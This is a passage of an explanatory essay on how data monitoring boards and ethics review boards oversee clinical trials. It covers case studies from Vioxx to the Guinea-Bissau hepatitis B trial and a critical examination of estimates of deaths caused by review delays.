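These figures may also explain why the company saw no problem. If the three groups were about the same size, about 7% or 8% of all patients in the trial had had such an event. In Pliant's earlier, smaller trial, the rate was 7% on the drug and 10% on placebo, so the combined figure would have looked normal.

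In March, Pliant still had hopes for bexotegrast. Patients on it had better lung capacity, and the company talked of testing lower doses. By late June it had analysed all the data and given up on the drug for this disease. According to Pliant Therapeutics (2025), the higher dose had preserved 46 millilitres of lung capacity compared with placebo at 12 weeks but only 8 at 24 weeks. The lower dose had preserved 72 and 58, and only the 72 was statistically significant. The company counted worsening of the disease, hospital stays for breathing trouble and deaths together, and patients on the drug were more likely to have one of these. Their disease took 33 weeks on average to progress, and Pliant suggested that this was why the earlier trial, in which patients took the drug for about 16 weeks, had not revealed the danger.

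All these numbers come from Pliant, but it had no obvious reason to make its own drug look worse. The board was right, and the second opinion took about two and a half weeks. The arrangement would have faced a much harder test if the panel had disagreed, because Pliant would then have had two conflicting recommendations, one of them from a panel it had chosen after hearing the board's.

### A board that doubted its company

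On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective at preventing symptomatic illness in a trial of more than 32,000 people, mostly in the United States. The figure came from an interim analysis of 141 cases, using data up to 17 February. The monitoring board had seen more recent data, which put the vaccine's effectiveness between 69% and 74%.

That night the board wrote to AstraZeneca and the government agencies supporting the trial, complaining that the company had published the most favourable figure instead of the most recent and complete one. Shortly after midnight, one of those agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, announced that the board was concerned that AstraZeneca might have used outdated information. AstraZeneca replied that it had fixed the February cut-off in advance. Within two days it published a fuller analysis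 of 190 cases, which put effectiveness at 76%. The final report in a medical journal gave 74%.

The board was right to object, because people deciding whether to be vaccinated deserved the newest figures, and the company could have published them from the start. But several European countries had suspended the vaccine earlier that month over rare blood clots, and a public dispute about its American data probably damaged confidence in it more than a difference of three to five percentage points did.

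The board could act so quickly because AstraZeneca had not appointed it. The institute had set up a single board for several of the vaccine trials that the US government was supporting, so the members could write to someone other than the company. They objected to what the company was telling the public, which no stopping boundary covers, and were not asking anyone to stop the trial. A board that reports only to the company would have had to complain to the people who wrote the press release.

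### A company that published the secret

Independent board members are little help if the company sees a trial's early results and publishes them. Orexigen Therapeutics made Contrave, a weight-loss pill that combines naltrexone and bupropion. The FDA wanted to be sure that the pill did not cause heart attacks or strokes, so Orexigen ran a trial called LIGHT, which enrolled about 8,900 overweight people at increased risk of both. The agency agreed to consider approval after a quarter of the expected events if the data ruled out a large increase in risk. The trial would then continue until it could rule out a smaller increase. Under this plan, some people at the company had to see the early results while the trial was running.

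At that first look, 35 people on Contrave and 59 on placebo had suffered a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease. The FDA approved the drug in September 2014. In March 2015 Orexigen made these figures public through a patent and a notice to investors. The drug, which had been tested for harm, now seemed to prevent about two in five of these events, and Orexigen's share price rose sharply.

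The apparent benefit soon faded. By the halfway point there had been 90 events on the drug and 102 on placebo, and in the second quarter of the trial the drug group had done worse, with 55 events to 43. Unlike the early lead for ddI in the HIV trial, this one had become public, giving doctors and patients reason to believe that the pill protected the heart. The academics leading the trial recommended stopping it, and the company agreed. Fleming and colleagues cite it as a case in which a serious breach of confidentiality spread misleading results and made the trial impossible to complete.

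Orexigen ruined the trial without influencing its monitoring board, because it had access to the interim results and a reason to publish them. Sponsors sometimes have good reasons to see results early, as Orexigen did, but they should name in advance the few people who will see the data and exclude anyone who deals with investors.

### Shares, fees and familiar faces

A well-known conflict of interest on a company's board involved the painkiller Vioxx. In late 1999, the monitoring board of a large Merck trial saw more heart problems and deaths among patients on Vioxx than among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The board let the trial continue to its planned end in 2000. In 2006, the American broadcaster NPR reported that the board's chairman and his wife had owned more than $70,000 of Merck shares, and that he had agreed to a consulting contract with the company as the trial was ending.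 By then, Merck had withdrawn Vioxx because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

Some experts believed at the time that naproxen protected the heart, which would have explained the difference in heart problems without Vioxx being harmful. Board members with no shares might therefore have made the same decision. But nobody can be sure that the shares didn't influence it, and that is reason enough to ban members from owning them.

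Repeat service on boards creates another possible conflict, which is harder to ban. In the survey by the HHS Office of Inspector General, three-quarters of board members had sat on more than one board, and the average member had sat on five. One of Fleming's co-authors lists board work for 14 companies and research funders. Experience makes a better monitor, and nine of the ten NIH institutes offered new members no formal training, so organisers return to people who have done the job before. But members who want more board work depend on being invited again, and a reputation for ending trials may not help them. On the other hand, companies may want members with that reputation, because it makes a favourable result more believable. No one seems to have measured which effect is stronger.

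Fleming and colleagues suggest that the academics who lead a trial's steering committee could recruit the board, and that they or the trial's data centre could pay its members. The money would still come from the company, but its executives would no longer choose the members. This seems an easy improvement, although academics who have spent years designing a trial also want it to succeed.

### When the sponsor is the government

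Staff at a public agency may have argued for a trial's funding and may not want to see it fail, even though the agency has no product to sell. The Inspector General's review found that staff from nine of the ten institutes had attended closed sessions where boards reviewed interim data. Half of the 30 lead investigators who answered a survey thought the staff should stay out of these sessions. Some board members said the staff took notes, arranged meetings and helped the board make informed decisions. Most members did not think their independence had suffered, and only 14 of 180 thought their board was not independent of NIH.

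NIH did not accept that its staff's presence at board meetings was a conflict of interest, though it agreed to define their role more clearly. The reviewers had not checked whether any recommendation was biased, so they could criticise only the appearance of bias. An institute could easily let one person attend to take the minutes and keep out the staff who had championed the trial.

The same review offers a rare count of what boards recommended and how sponsors responded, because the reviewers could read the minutes. In 39 trials with 399 closed meetings, boards recommended stopping seven times, and all seven trials ended. Four of the treatments were ineffective and the other three trials could not recruit enough patients, so no institute had to give up a promising treatment on its board's recommendation. The trials were also publicly funded and finished in 2009 and 2010, so they are little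 evidence of how a company would respond when its share price depends on the result.

The reviewers also found that in 14 of the 39 trials the board looked only at blinded data at every meeting. Nobody knows whether these boards had asked for more. Such a board might have no conflicts of interest and still miss the kind of harm that Pliant's board caught. NIH agreed that all its institutes' policies should give board members access to the unblinded data.

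### Who pays if someone sues?

Board members may be sued by injured patients who argue that the board should have stopped a trial sooner, or by investors who argue that it should not have stopped the trial at all. Fleming and colleagues report that few boards have faced lawsuits, but that over about a decade several members had become defendants or had to testify. Their evidence comes from private conversations, so the true number is uncertain. Even a member who wins can lose months of work and a good deal of money.

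Board members can ask the company to indemnify them, meaning to promise to cover their legal costs and any damages. Some companies instead offer contracts that require the members to indemnify the company. Others cover a member only if she uses the company's lawyers, which is awkward if the dispute is about whether the company ignored her. Some exclude negligence without saying who decides whether she was negligent. Companies often use a contract they wrote for consultants who help develop their products, although the purpose of that job is nearly the opposite of a board member's.

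The Antideficiency Act, a federal law, prevents NIH from indemnifying people who are not government employees, so members of its monitoring boards have to rely on their universities or other insurance.

Some experts at the 2015 meeting feared that full legal protection would make boards reckless. Others pointed out that car insurance covers negligent drivers without apparently making them drive much worse. Fleming and colleagues side with the second group, and would withdraw protection only if a court found gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud. Their position seems right, because a board member has little to gain from recklessness, while one who fears a lawsuit may choose whatever is easiest to defend in court, even if it is not best for patients.

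### What an ignored board can do

Suppose the monitoring board for a heart pill trial recommends stopping because more patients are dying on the pill, and the company decides to continue, as it is legally entitled to do. The members can put their reasons in writing, ask to meet the executives or the steering committee, and hold their next meeting in two weeks instead of six months. If the company still refuses, their position is difficult because most have signed confidentiality agreements that last well beyond the end of the trial. Fleming and colleagues ask what members should do if they believe a company is withholding information from patients or the public in a way that raises serious scientific or ethical concerns. They report that such cases have occurred, but rarely, and that some people have considered a form of mediation.

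The FDA's draft guidance describes no way for a board to take a complaint directly to the agency. When the FDA has safety information from another trial that a board ought to consider, it may ask the sponsor to arrange a conversation or a meeting with the board. Because the FDA initiates this contact and the sponsor arranges it, it is of little use to a board with a complaint about the sponsor.

The members can also resign. If the charter follows the FDA's advice on changes of membership, the agency should learn of the resignations and ask why. Resignation is probably more useful as a threat, because once the members leave, nobody independent is monitoring the patients until the company chooses replacements.

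Companies and monitoring boards would do better to agree on exceptions to confidentiality before a trial begins, when neither side knows which of them will want to speak out. The charter could allow the board to write to the FDA and the ethics boards if the company rejects its safety advice or misreports the trial's results, and the members' confidentiality agreements could permit those letters. A company that expects to follow its board's advice would give up very little by agreeing.

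## How does an ethics review board reach a decision, and does its review protect people?

If a company ignores a monitoring board, the board would do well to write to the ethics boards, which can withdraw permission for a trial. But ethics boards seldom refuse a trial outright, and mostly send protocols back for changes. Some trials they approved have gone badly wrong, and nobody has found a good way to count the people the changes protected.

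### One protocol, from application to vote

Suppose a cardiologist at one of the eighty hospitals asks her own ethics review board for permission to join the heart pill trial. She sends the protocol, the consent form, the poster that will hang in the clinic, and the investigator's brochure, which summarises what the company knows about the pill from animals and earlier patients. The board's staff first work out how much review the study needs.

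Some research is exempt from most of the Common Rule. If the cardiologist only wanted to hand out an anonymous questionnaire about diet, someone in the board's office would probably confirm the exemption, and no member would vote. The chair or one experienced member can give a study expedited review if it carries no more than minimal risk and its procedures are on a government list, which includes taking a little blood from healthy adults. Minimal risk is no greater than the risk people ordinarily meet in daily life or in a routine medical examination. The full board reviews riskier studies, such as a trial of an unproven heart pill.

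Often one or two members read everything closely and present the trial to the rest. A member who is also an investigator in the trial may answer questions but can't vote. The board then has to decide whether the trial meets the criteria in the regulations.

The trial must keep risks as low as sound design allows. The board might ask the company to run its liver tests on blood that the hospital would draw anyway. It might also object to a trial too small to answer its question, since the patients would be taking risks for nothing. When the board weighs the remaining risks against the benefits, it counts only the risks and benefits of the research, not those of the usual heart drugs, which patients would take in any case. It is also supposed to ignore the long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as those on public policy, so a member can't oppose the trial for fear that a successful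 pill will bankrupt the health service.

The company must choose patients fairly, so a plan to recruit mainly in hospitals for the poor would need a good explanation. The consent form must describe the purpose, the foreseeable risks and the alternatives, and must make clear that patients can leave at any time without penalty. The board also checks the arrangements for monitoring the data, for privacy, and for protecting patients who are easy to pressure. However, the sociologist Charles Lidz and his colleagues recorded board meetings at American medical centres and reported in 2012 that members discussed consent in most reviews but often did not discuss other criteria aloud.

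The board can approve the trial as it stands or refuse it. If it wants exact changes, such as a new sentence in the consent form, the chair can check them and the trial can start. If it has a question whose answer might determine whether the trial meets the criteria, such as why nobody tests patients' kidneys between the third month and the twelfth, it usually defers the decision to another full meeting.

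At each yearly review, the cardiologist reports how many patients have enrolled and left, what harms they suffered, what new research has appeared and what the monitoring board recommended. The ethics board's members apply the same criteria again, relying heavily on what she tells them. They may watch her obtain a patient's consent, or send someone else to watch, but boards rarely do.

### How often boards refuse, and how often they disagree

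No American register records how ethics boards vote. The published figures come from scattered surveys and single studies, and they suggest that boards rarely refuse studies but routinely demand changes. For example, Lee Green, a family physician, and his colleagues sought approval only to observe how 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs followed guidelines on high blood pressure. They reported in 2006 that one site had refused the study as too risky, while about three-quarters had made them resubmit it at least once.

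A low refusal rate is hard to interpret. It could mean that boards approve nearly everything with little scrutiny, or that researchers know what a board would refuse and don't propose it. The rate also leaves out changes made during review, since a trial counts as approved even if the board first persuaded the company to abandon a reckless dose.

The disagreement between boards is easier to interpret. Green's study was suitable for expedited review, but only 10 of the 43 sites expedited it. One exempted it, and 31 sent it to a full meeting. At 23 sites, the board insisted on consent form passages unrelated to the study. Rita McWilliams and her colleagues had found the same problem in 2003 with a genetic study of cystic fibrosis. Of the 31 boards that reviewed it, 7 gave it expedited review and 24 gave it full review, and they required one to four separate consent forms.

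Some variation between boards is useful, because a board may know that half its hospital's patients speak Spanish, or that no doctor is on the ward at night. But a cheek swab or a blood sample carries much the same risk everywhere. Laura Stark, a historian and sociologist who sat in on board meetings, argues persuasively in *Behind Closed Doors* (2012) that members treat a new study as they treated the last one like it. Each board's decisions therefore become consistent with its own past decisions but diverge from those of other boards.

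The Common Rule now requires most multi-site studies to use a single review board. This prevents disagreements between boards, but the one board can still be wrong, and if it is careless, no other board will catch its mistakes.

### Colleagues and customers

A university's ethics board reviews the university's own research. Its members may know the applicant, and the university wants her grants and the prestige of her results. The regulations require one outside member and keep members from voting on their own studies, but they don't stop a university from reviewing a study that will make it money.

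A commercial board, which belongs to no hospital or university, has a different problem because the sponsor usually pays it. The sponsor owes the fee whatever the board decides, but after a refusal it can take its future trials to another board. In 2002 the FDA considered requiring sponsors to tell a second board what the first had decided, but it dropped the idea in 2006.

Commercial boards reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. The number of these boards fell over the same period, mostly because of mergers, which GAO's 2023 report, *Actions Needed to Improve Federal Oversight and Examine Effectiveness*, links partly to private equity investment. Elizabeth Warren's Senate office (2023) argued that the private equity owners were worsening conflicts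 of interest. That is plausible, but GAO did not show that commercial boards make worse decisions. They have full-time staff and see far more drug trials than most hospital boards do, so they may well notice problems that a committee of busy volunteers would miss.

GAO told Congress in March 2009 that it had tested three such boards itself. Its investigators had invented a company, a surgeon and a gel called Adhesiabloc. Under the protocol, the surgeon would pour up to a litre of the gel into a woman's abdomen after an operation to stop her organs sticking together. Two boards refused, and a member of one thought it was the riskiest proposal the board had ever seen. The third, Coast IRB of Colorado, approved the study unanimously. Its reviewer thought the gel was probably very safe, and nobody at the board discovered that the company and the surgeon did not exist.

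The investigators also invented an ethics board and advertised its services, and a real company asked it to approve research involving surgery. Coast complained that GAO had defrauded it, but according to documents that Congress obtained, Coast had refused almost none of the more than 350 proposals it had considered in the previous five years. Under pressure from the FDA, Coast stopped approving new studies that the agency regulates, and it soon closed. A test of three boards can't show how common such carelessness is, but it does show that a board could have very low standards and plenty of customers until an undercover test exposed it.

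Federal inspectors are unlikely to find such a board quickly. In a 2023 report, GAO counted about 2,300 American boards, run by some 1,800 organisations. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. At that rate, visiting every organisation once would take more than thirteen years. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the Common Rule for the health department, aimed for three or four routine inspections a year.

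GAO asked the FDA and OHRP to assess each year whether they were inspecting enough boards. The FDA found that commercial boards, which reviewed about half of the research it regulates, had made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each commercial board at least once every five years, and GAO expects to close the recommendation once it has seen the FDA's written procedures. OHRP has made less progress. In December 2025 the health department reported that OHRP was still developing a new way to choose boards for inspection, and that staff cuts would slow the work.

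### Approved studies that went wrong

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a rare liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. He controlled it with pills and a strict diet. In September 1999 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania infused him with a virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene, to find out what dose patients could tolerate. They did not expect it to cure him. He had a severe immune reaction and died four days after the infusion.

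The university's ethics board, the FDA and a federal committee on gene therapy had all reviewed the trial. The FDA later found that the investigators had given Gelsinger the virus although his ammonia level was above the protocol's limit. They had also failed to promptly report serious liver reactions in earlier patients that should have halted the trial. The ethics board could not act on reactions it had not heard about, but it had a chance to protect Gelsinger through the consent form, which it was responsible for. The form he signed did not mention that monkeys had died after much larger doses of a similar virus, although a version seen by the federal committee did.

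Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, worked at an asthma research centre at Johns Hopkins University. In 2001 she volunteered for an experiment there on how healthy lungs keep their airways open. She inhaled hexamethonium, a blood pressure drug that doctors had long since stopped using. She developed a cough, then her lungs failed, and she died about a month later.

Her death was easier to prevent. The board had asked for evidence that inhaling the drug was safe, and the investigator had sent a few small studies covering about twenty people. Papers from the 1950s had linked hexamethonium to lung damage, but the database he searched did not go back that far. Nobody on the board seems to have repeated the search, or insisted on asking the FDA whether the experiment needed its permission. The first volunteer had developed a cough and shortness of breath, and the investigator continued the study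 without telling the board. Afterwards, federal officials found that most new studies at Johns Hopkins had never been discussed individually at a full board meeting. They suspended nearly all the university's federally funded research on people for several days.

In March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human test of an antibody called TGN1412 at a private research unit in a London hospital. Two received a placebo. The six who received the antibody became critically ill within hours as their immune systems attacked their own organs. All six survived, but one lost parts of his fingers and all his toes.

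The British drug regulator and a local ethics committee had both approved the trial. The dose was 1/500 of one that monkeys had tolerated, but human immune cells respond to this antibody differently from monkeys'. The committee could hardly have been expected to work that out when the regulator's scientists had not. However, the protocol also allowed staff to infuse the men about ten minutes apart. The first symptoms took an hour or more to appear, and by then all six had received the drug. A committee member with no knowledge of immunology could have asked what would happen if the first man fell ill after an hour. A government inquiry later recommended that researchers testing drugs like this one treat one person first and wait.

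Boards approve many thousands of studies, and these three are famous because they failed, so they show where review is weak but not how often it fails. The boards relied on the investigators for facts, and in two of the three cases the investigators withheld a warning sign seen in earlier volunteers. Asking the questions that might have protected Roche and five of the six men in London took little expertise, but it required someone willing to delay a study that looked routine.

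### The trial in Guinea-Bissau

In December 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) awarded $1.6 million to researchers at the University of Southern Denmark for a trial in 14,000 newborns in Guinea-Bissau. Their group, the Bandim Health Project, has worked in the country since 1978. Half the babies would receive a hepatitis B vaccine at birth and the other half at six weeks, when the country's vaccination schedule starts. The researchers accepted that the birth dose prevents infection. They wanted to study its effect on children's overall health and survival, and had to do so before the country began giving it to every newborn, which it planned to do by 2028.

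Associated Press' *US awards no-bid contract to Denmark scientists studying hepatitis B vaccine* reported that the award had skipped the customary ethics review and that, according to a CDC official, the health department had told the agency to approve it. Bandim Health Project's *Hepatitis B Birth-Dose Trial in Guinea-Bissau* (2026) states that the country's national ethics committee approved the trial on 5 November 2025, and that Danish committees don't review studies conducted entirely abroad. Three weeks after that approval, soldiers overthrew the government. On 22 January 2026 the new health minister announced that the trial was "suspended or cancelled". According to Cullinan's *‘Suspended or Cancelled’* (2026), the minister first told journalists that the ethics committee had not met about the trial, and later that it had lacked the technical resources to approve it. No public record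 seems to settle which explanation is true.

The World Health Organization soon condemned the design. According to WHO's *Statement on the Planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Vaccine Trial in Guinea-Bissau*, the birth dose prevents 70–95% of mother-to-child infections, and about 90% of babies infected at birth become lifelong carriers, at high risk of liver disease. WHO accepts an untreated group in a vaccine trial only if no proven treatment exists or the trial can't answer a critical question without such a group. The researchers replied that no child would receive less than national policy provided, and half would receive more.

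In the 1990s, scientists had a similar dispute over American-funded trials in poor countries, where researchers gave some pregnant women with HIV a placebo although an earlier trial had shown that AZT cut transmission to their babies by two-thirds. Defenders pointed out that the women would otherwise have received nothing. The Bandim researchers reject the comparison because no child in their trial would receive less than the national standard, but that is the same defence. Both disputes are about whether researchers owe participants the best proven care or only the care they would otherwise get.

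In February the University of Southern Denmark put the trial on hold, and its dean of health sciences, Ole Skøtt, mentioned possible conflicts of interest in the local approval, according to CIDRAP's *Danish university places hold on controversial hepatitis B vaccine study in Guinea-Bissau*. The researchers then revised the protocol. The main change was that staff would test mothers before the birth, vaccinate the babies of those carrying the virus, and exclude those babies from the trial, according to UA.News' *University of Southern Denmark committee approves study in Guinea-Bissau*, which relays a Guardian report. The remaining babies could still catch the virus from relatives or neighbours in their first weeks.

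The university's new dean told CIDRAP, in *Hepatitis B vaccine study condemned as unethical wins approval from Danish university*, that an ethics committee in Guinea-Bissau approved the revised protocol in the summer. The university's own committee voted for it on 30 September, and the dean also approved it. Africanews' *La Guinée-Bissau renonce à un essai clinique dangereux pour les nourrissons* (2026) reports that six of the committee's fifteen members resigned over the vote. One of the two members who had presented the study to the others was among the six, and objected that it entered children in a lottery to test a hypothesis.

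The government in Bissau still had not authorised the trial. In January it had banned hepatitis B vaccine trials in children, according to *Why a US-funded vaccine trial on babies was cancelled in Guinea-Bissau*, a BBC article in Graphic Online. In October the health minister insisted that the suspension remained in force, and police raided the project's offices and seized vaccines. Dominican Republic Post's *Why Guinea-Bissau halted a controversial hepatitis vaccine trial for babies* (2026) reports that by early November a researcher had confirmed that the trial was over because it had failed to get government approval.

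Committees in two countries approved the trial, but a government stopped it. The original design deserved rejection, because a blood test could have identified the babies in most danger and the researchers had chosen not to use one. The revised design is harder to judge. Earlier studies in Guinea-Bissau and The Gambia raised the possibility that the vaccine increases deaths from other causes, and the question is whether they are credible enough to justify leaving thousands of babies unvaccinated for six weeks. WHO had not seen sufficient evidence of such an increase when it judged the original version. WHO's representative in the country complained that he could find no public protocol, and the researchers have not published the revised one. Publishing both protocols, with the committees' reasons, would have let outsiders check whether anyone had answered the objections.

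### Why protection is hard to measure

The most direct way to test whether ethics review protects people would be to compare injuries in studies with and without it, but no ethics board would approve the unreviewed studies. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. In 2015, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and his colleagues reported on 11,028 healthy people who had taken drugs in early trials run by Pfizer. Only 34 had a serious adverse event, and none died. This is reassuring about the trials, but the company's own doctors and the regulators also helped keep them safe, so nobody can tell how much the boards contributed.

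Consent forms offer a more direct test, because boards control the wording. In 2003 Michael Paasche-Orlow and his colleagues checked the sample text that American medical schools' ethics boards offered to researchers. Many of the boards had set a reading level for consent forms, often that of a 13- or 14-year-old, but only 8% of those boards met their own standard in the sample text. A form that patients can't follow does little to protect them.

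Few studies come even this close to measuring protection. In 2008, Carl Coleman and Marie-Charlotte Bouësseau argued that people who evaluate boards look at membership, paperwork and procedure, and neglect what happens to participants. In 2011, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 studies of American boards. They found plenty about how boards work, how long they take and how much they differ, but hardly anything about whether review made participants safer.

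In the United States, GAO found in 2023 that neither the FDA nor OHRP had assessed how well boards protect people, and it recommended that they bring experts together to work out how to do it. They did so, and SACHRP (2023), the committee that advises the US health secretary on research participants, sent its proposals that October. A public meeting discussed four possible approaches a year later. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented, although the agencies had adopted no new measure.

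GAO's suggestions included testing boards with mock protocols, as it had done without their knowledge in 2009. An agency could write a protocol with deliberate faults, such as an exclusion rule that nobody checks or a dose given to six people before the first has had time to react, and send it to a hundred boards that had agreed to take part. It would learn which faults boards catch and whether commercial boards catch fewer than university boards. Boards that knew they were being tested might read more carefully than usual, so the results would probably overstate how well they normally review. The test would still be the first large-scale measurement of this kind, and it would put no patient at risk.

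## Are ethics review boards too cautious and too slow?

Testing boards on mock protocols with planted faults would measure how often they miss a danger, but not how often they hold up a sound study. Critics think boards make the second mistake far more often, and that boards have good reason to err in that direction. The critics have a strong case about interviews, surveys and other low-risk research. Their case about drug trials relies on much shakier estimates of lives lost to delay, and a good part of the delay comes from contracts, budgets and the researchers themselves.

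### Why a board might prefer to say no

Carl Schneider, a professor of law and medicine at the University of Michigan, wants to abolish ethics boards. A 2015 review of his book *The Censor's Hand* on the blog In Spite of the Tennis lists his charges, including that nobody can show boards do good, that they overdo informed consent, and that they are "built to err". He told Inside Higher Ed that boards err toward caution because they risk little by refusing a study, since researchers can't risk antagonising a body whose decisions nobody reviews. If a board approves a study, it may be blamed for any trouble that follows, deservedly or not, and its university may face lawsuits and federal sanctions.

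If the board approves the heart pill trial and a patient dies of liver failure, her family, the newspapers and federal inspectors will all want to know who allowed it. If the board instead spends three months rewriting the consent form, and the pill turns out to save lives, some people will die who would have lived had it reached pharmacies three months earlier. Their families will never know this, so they won't complain to the board.

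Suppose a board member thinks approving a bad trial and blocking a good one are equally harmful. If she felt both harms fully, she would block a trial only when she thought it more likely than not to turn out badly. But if she feels only a tenth of the harm from blocking, because she never meets the people it hurts, she will block any trial she thinks has more than a one-in-eleven chance of turning out badly, even if she is neither timid nor foolish.

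Boards rarely refuse studies, though, so the argument better explains why they so often ask for changes. Asking for another paragraph in the consent form takes the board almost no effort and protects it if something goes wrong, while the researcher bears the delay.

Simon Whitney, a family doctor and lawyer at Baylor College of Medicine, blames the people who supervise the boards more than the members. In his book *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023), he describes how fear of federal regulators, lawyers and reporters made boards stricter from the late 1990s. *AstralCodexTen IRB history error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two waves of enforcement, one between 1998 and 2000 and another after Ellen Roche's death at Johns Hopkins in 2001. After either wave, a university lawyer could reasonably conclude that boards should err on the side of caution.

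Commercial boards have an incentive to be lenient, because a sponsor may take its future trials elsewhere if a board is too strict. Schneider's argument therefore applies best to university boards, whose researchers usually cannot choose another board.

### Interviews as if they were drug trials

Zachary Schrag, a historian at George Mason University, argues that boards should never have had authority over most social science. His *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) describes how federal officials wrote rules with medical experiments in mind and then applied them to social scientists, few of whom had a say in the drafting. After a campaign led by Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, the 1981 regulations exempted most surveys and interviews. In the 1990s, federal officials advised universities not to let researchers decide for themselves whether their work was exempt, and boards regained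 much of their lost authority.

Ethics review boards have sometimes made absurd decisions. In 2006 the American Association of University Professors reported that one board told a linguist studying a tribe with no written language to have tribe members read and sign a consent form. Another told a white doctoral student not to interview Black doctoral students about their careers because the interviews might traumatise them.

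Schrag also argues, more basically, that a board misunderstands a historian's work if it asks her to minimise the risks to the people she interviews. A doctor should never try to harm her patient, but a historian who interviews a retired general about a massacre may properly publish something that ruins his reputation.

Social scientists can harm people too. In the 1960s the sociologist Laud Humphreys watched men have sex with strangers in public toilets, traced some of them through their car number plates, and interviewed them at home a year later while pretending to conduct a health survey. If his notes had leaked, the men could have lost their families and jobs. A rule that required review only for studies that deceive people or record secrets that can be traced to them would have covered Humphreys's study and exempted most interview studies.

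### The heart attack trial

The critics' best-known example of a deadly delay is ISIS-2, a trial of treatments for people who had just had a heart attack. Between 1985 and 1987, investigators in 16 countries randomised about 17,200 patients to an infusion of the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase, a month of aspirin, both or neither. After five weeks, 13.2% of patients who received neither had died of heart or blood vessel disease, compared with 8.0% of those who received both.

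British hospitals recruited about 6,000 of the patients and American hospitals only about 400. In Britain, a doctor could enrol a patient after barely mentioning the research. American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form, which takes about seven minutes to read, or longer for someone in pain. Rory Collins, one of the Oxford investigators who ran the trial, and his colleagues blamed the American consent rules for the slow recruitment and estimated that the delay had caused at least a few thousand deaths.

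In 2011 Whitney and Schneider worked this out for the United States. They multiplied four numbers.

Whitney and Schneider used hospital records to estimate how many patients could have benefited. American hospitals admitted 760,000 people with heart attacks in 1987, and data from the mid-1990s suggested that 31% of such patients were eligible for a clot-dissolving drug. That makes 235,600 eligible patients a year, or 19,633 a month. Whitney and Schneider used 5.6% as the share of these patients whom treatment would save.

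The estimated delay is based on recruitment rates. American hospitals enrolled about 12 patients a month, British hospitals 177, and hospitals in the other 14 countries 322 combined, for a total of 511. If American hospitals had matched the British rate, the total would have been 676 a month, and the trial would have finished about 8 months sooner.

By the investigators' account, fewer than 1% of American cardiologists used the drugs for heart attacks before ISIS-2. By 1998, 76% of eligible patients were receiving them.

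19,633 patients a month × 0.056 × 8 months × 0.75 ≈ 6,600 deaths

The ethicist David Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, gives their published result as 6,538, presumably because of rounding. City Journal's *Unblocking Medical Breakthroughs* quotes a range of 3,600 to 10,000. The range can be much wider if one questions the assumptions as well as the measurements.

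| Assumption changed | Approximate American deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 6,600 |
| Treatment saves 5.2% of patients, the difference the trial observed | 6,100 |
| The delay was 6 months, as Collins assumed | 4,900 |
| Consent rules explain half the gap between American and British recruitment | 3,900 |
| American hospitals would have recruited like the average of the other 14 countries | 600 |
| American hospitals would have matched the British rate per head of population | 16,500 |

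The delay is the weakest input. Nobody showed that the consent form explained the gap, and Whitney and Schneider admitted that they couldn't prove how much of it was due to the form. The trial's organisers worked in Oxford, and British hospitals recruited far more patients than those of a typical country in the trial, so it is optimistic to assume that American hospitals would have done as well as British ones with a shorter form. The figure of 600 is surely too low, however, since the United States is much bigger than most of the other 14 countries.

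Doctors take up new treatments gradually, but this affects the estimate less than it seems to. If the same gradual rise starts eight months later, the total number of patients who miss the treatment is still eight months' worth of the full increase. A more serious problem is that ISIS-2 did not cause all of that increase. An Italian trial of nearly 12,000 patients had reported in 1986 that streptokinase saved lives, and the FDA approved a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks in November 1987, nine months before ISIS-2 appeared in print. Some American doctors would have adopted the treatment without ISIS-2.

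The estimate also leaves out some deaths. It covers only the United States and counts only patients eligible for clot-dissolving drugs, although aspirin alone cut deaths by 23% and suits far more people. A few thousand deaths worldwide therefore seems believable, but the evidence can't support a figure as exact as 6,538.

Hunter has a different objection. He separates delay caused by procedure, such as waiting for a committee to meet, from delay caused by an ethical duty. Researchers ought to ask for consent whether or not a board requires it, so he thinks at least some, and perhaps most, of the ISIS-2 delay should not count against ethics review. His objection is right but incomplete. The duty is to tell a frightened patient what she needs to know, and it is hard to believe that this required a 1,750-word consent form. Boards control the wording of these forms, so they bear some responsibility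 for the excess length.

He also points out that ISIS-2 is an unusual choice. Delaying a trial of a treatment that doesn't work causes no deaths, and most trials have less dramatic results. Whitney and Schneider agreed that few delays would cause thousands of deaths, and presented their calculation as a method, which others have used to make much broader claims. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that reviewed Whitney's book, estimates that the stricter system has caused tens of thousands of deaths since the 1990s and prevented a single-digit number per decade. An estimate like that needs evidence from many trials, and nobody has done the calculation for more than a few.

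Hunter's last argument is less convincing. He says that researchers waiting for approval work on other projects, so they produce roughly as much research and save roughly as many lives. But if every project in a field waits three months, every result arrives three months late, even if researchers finish as many projects each year. Patients who fall ill in those three months lose the benefit.

In 2007, an Australian group led by David Christie used this reasoning to estimate that delays in ethics review led to 60 cancer deaths a year. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and survival was improving by about 1% a year, or 360 people. Ethics review of one cancer trial had taken two months, so the group took a sixth of 360. This calculation attributes the whole improvement to research that went through Australian boards, but much of it must have come from foreign trials, earlier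 diagnosis and less smoking.

### The Michigan checklist

Intensive care patients often have a central line, a tube that carries drugs into a large vein, and bacteria can follow it into the blood. Peter Pronovost, an intensive care doctor at Johns Hopkins, drew up a checklist for doctors inserting one. Infection Control Today lists its five steps: washing hands; cleaning the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine; wearing a mask, hat, gown and gloves and covering the patient with sterile drapes; avoiding the groin; and taking the line out as soon as possible.

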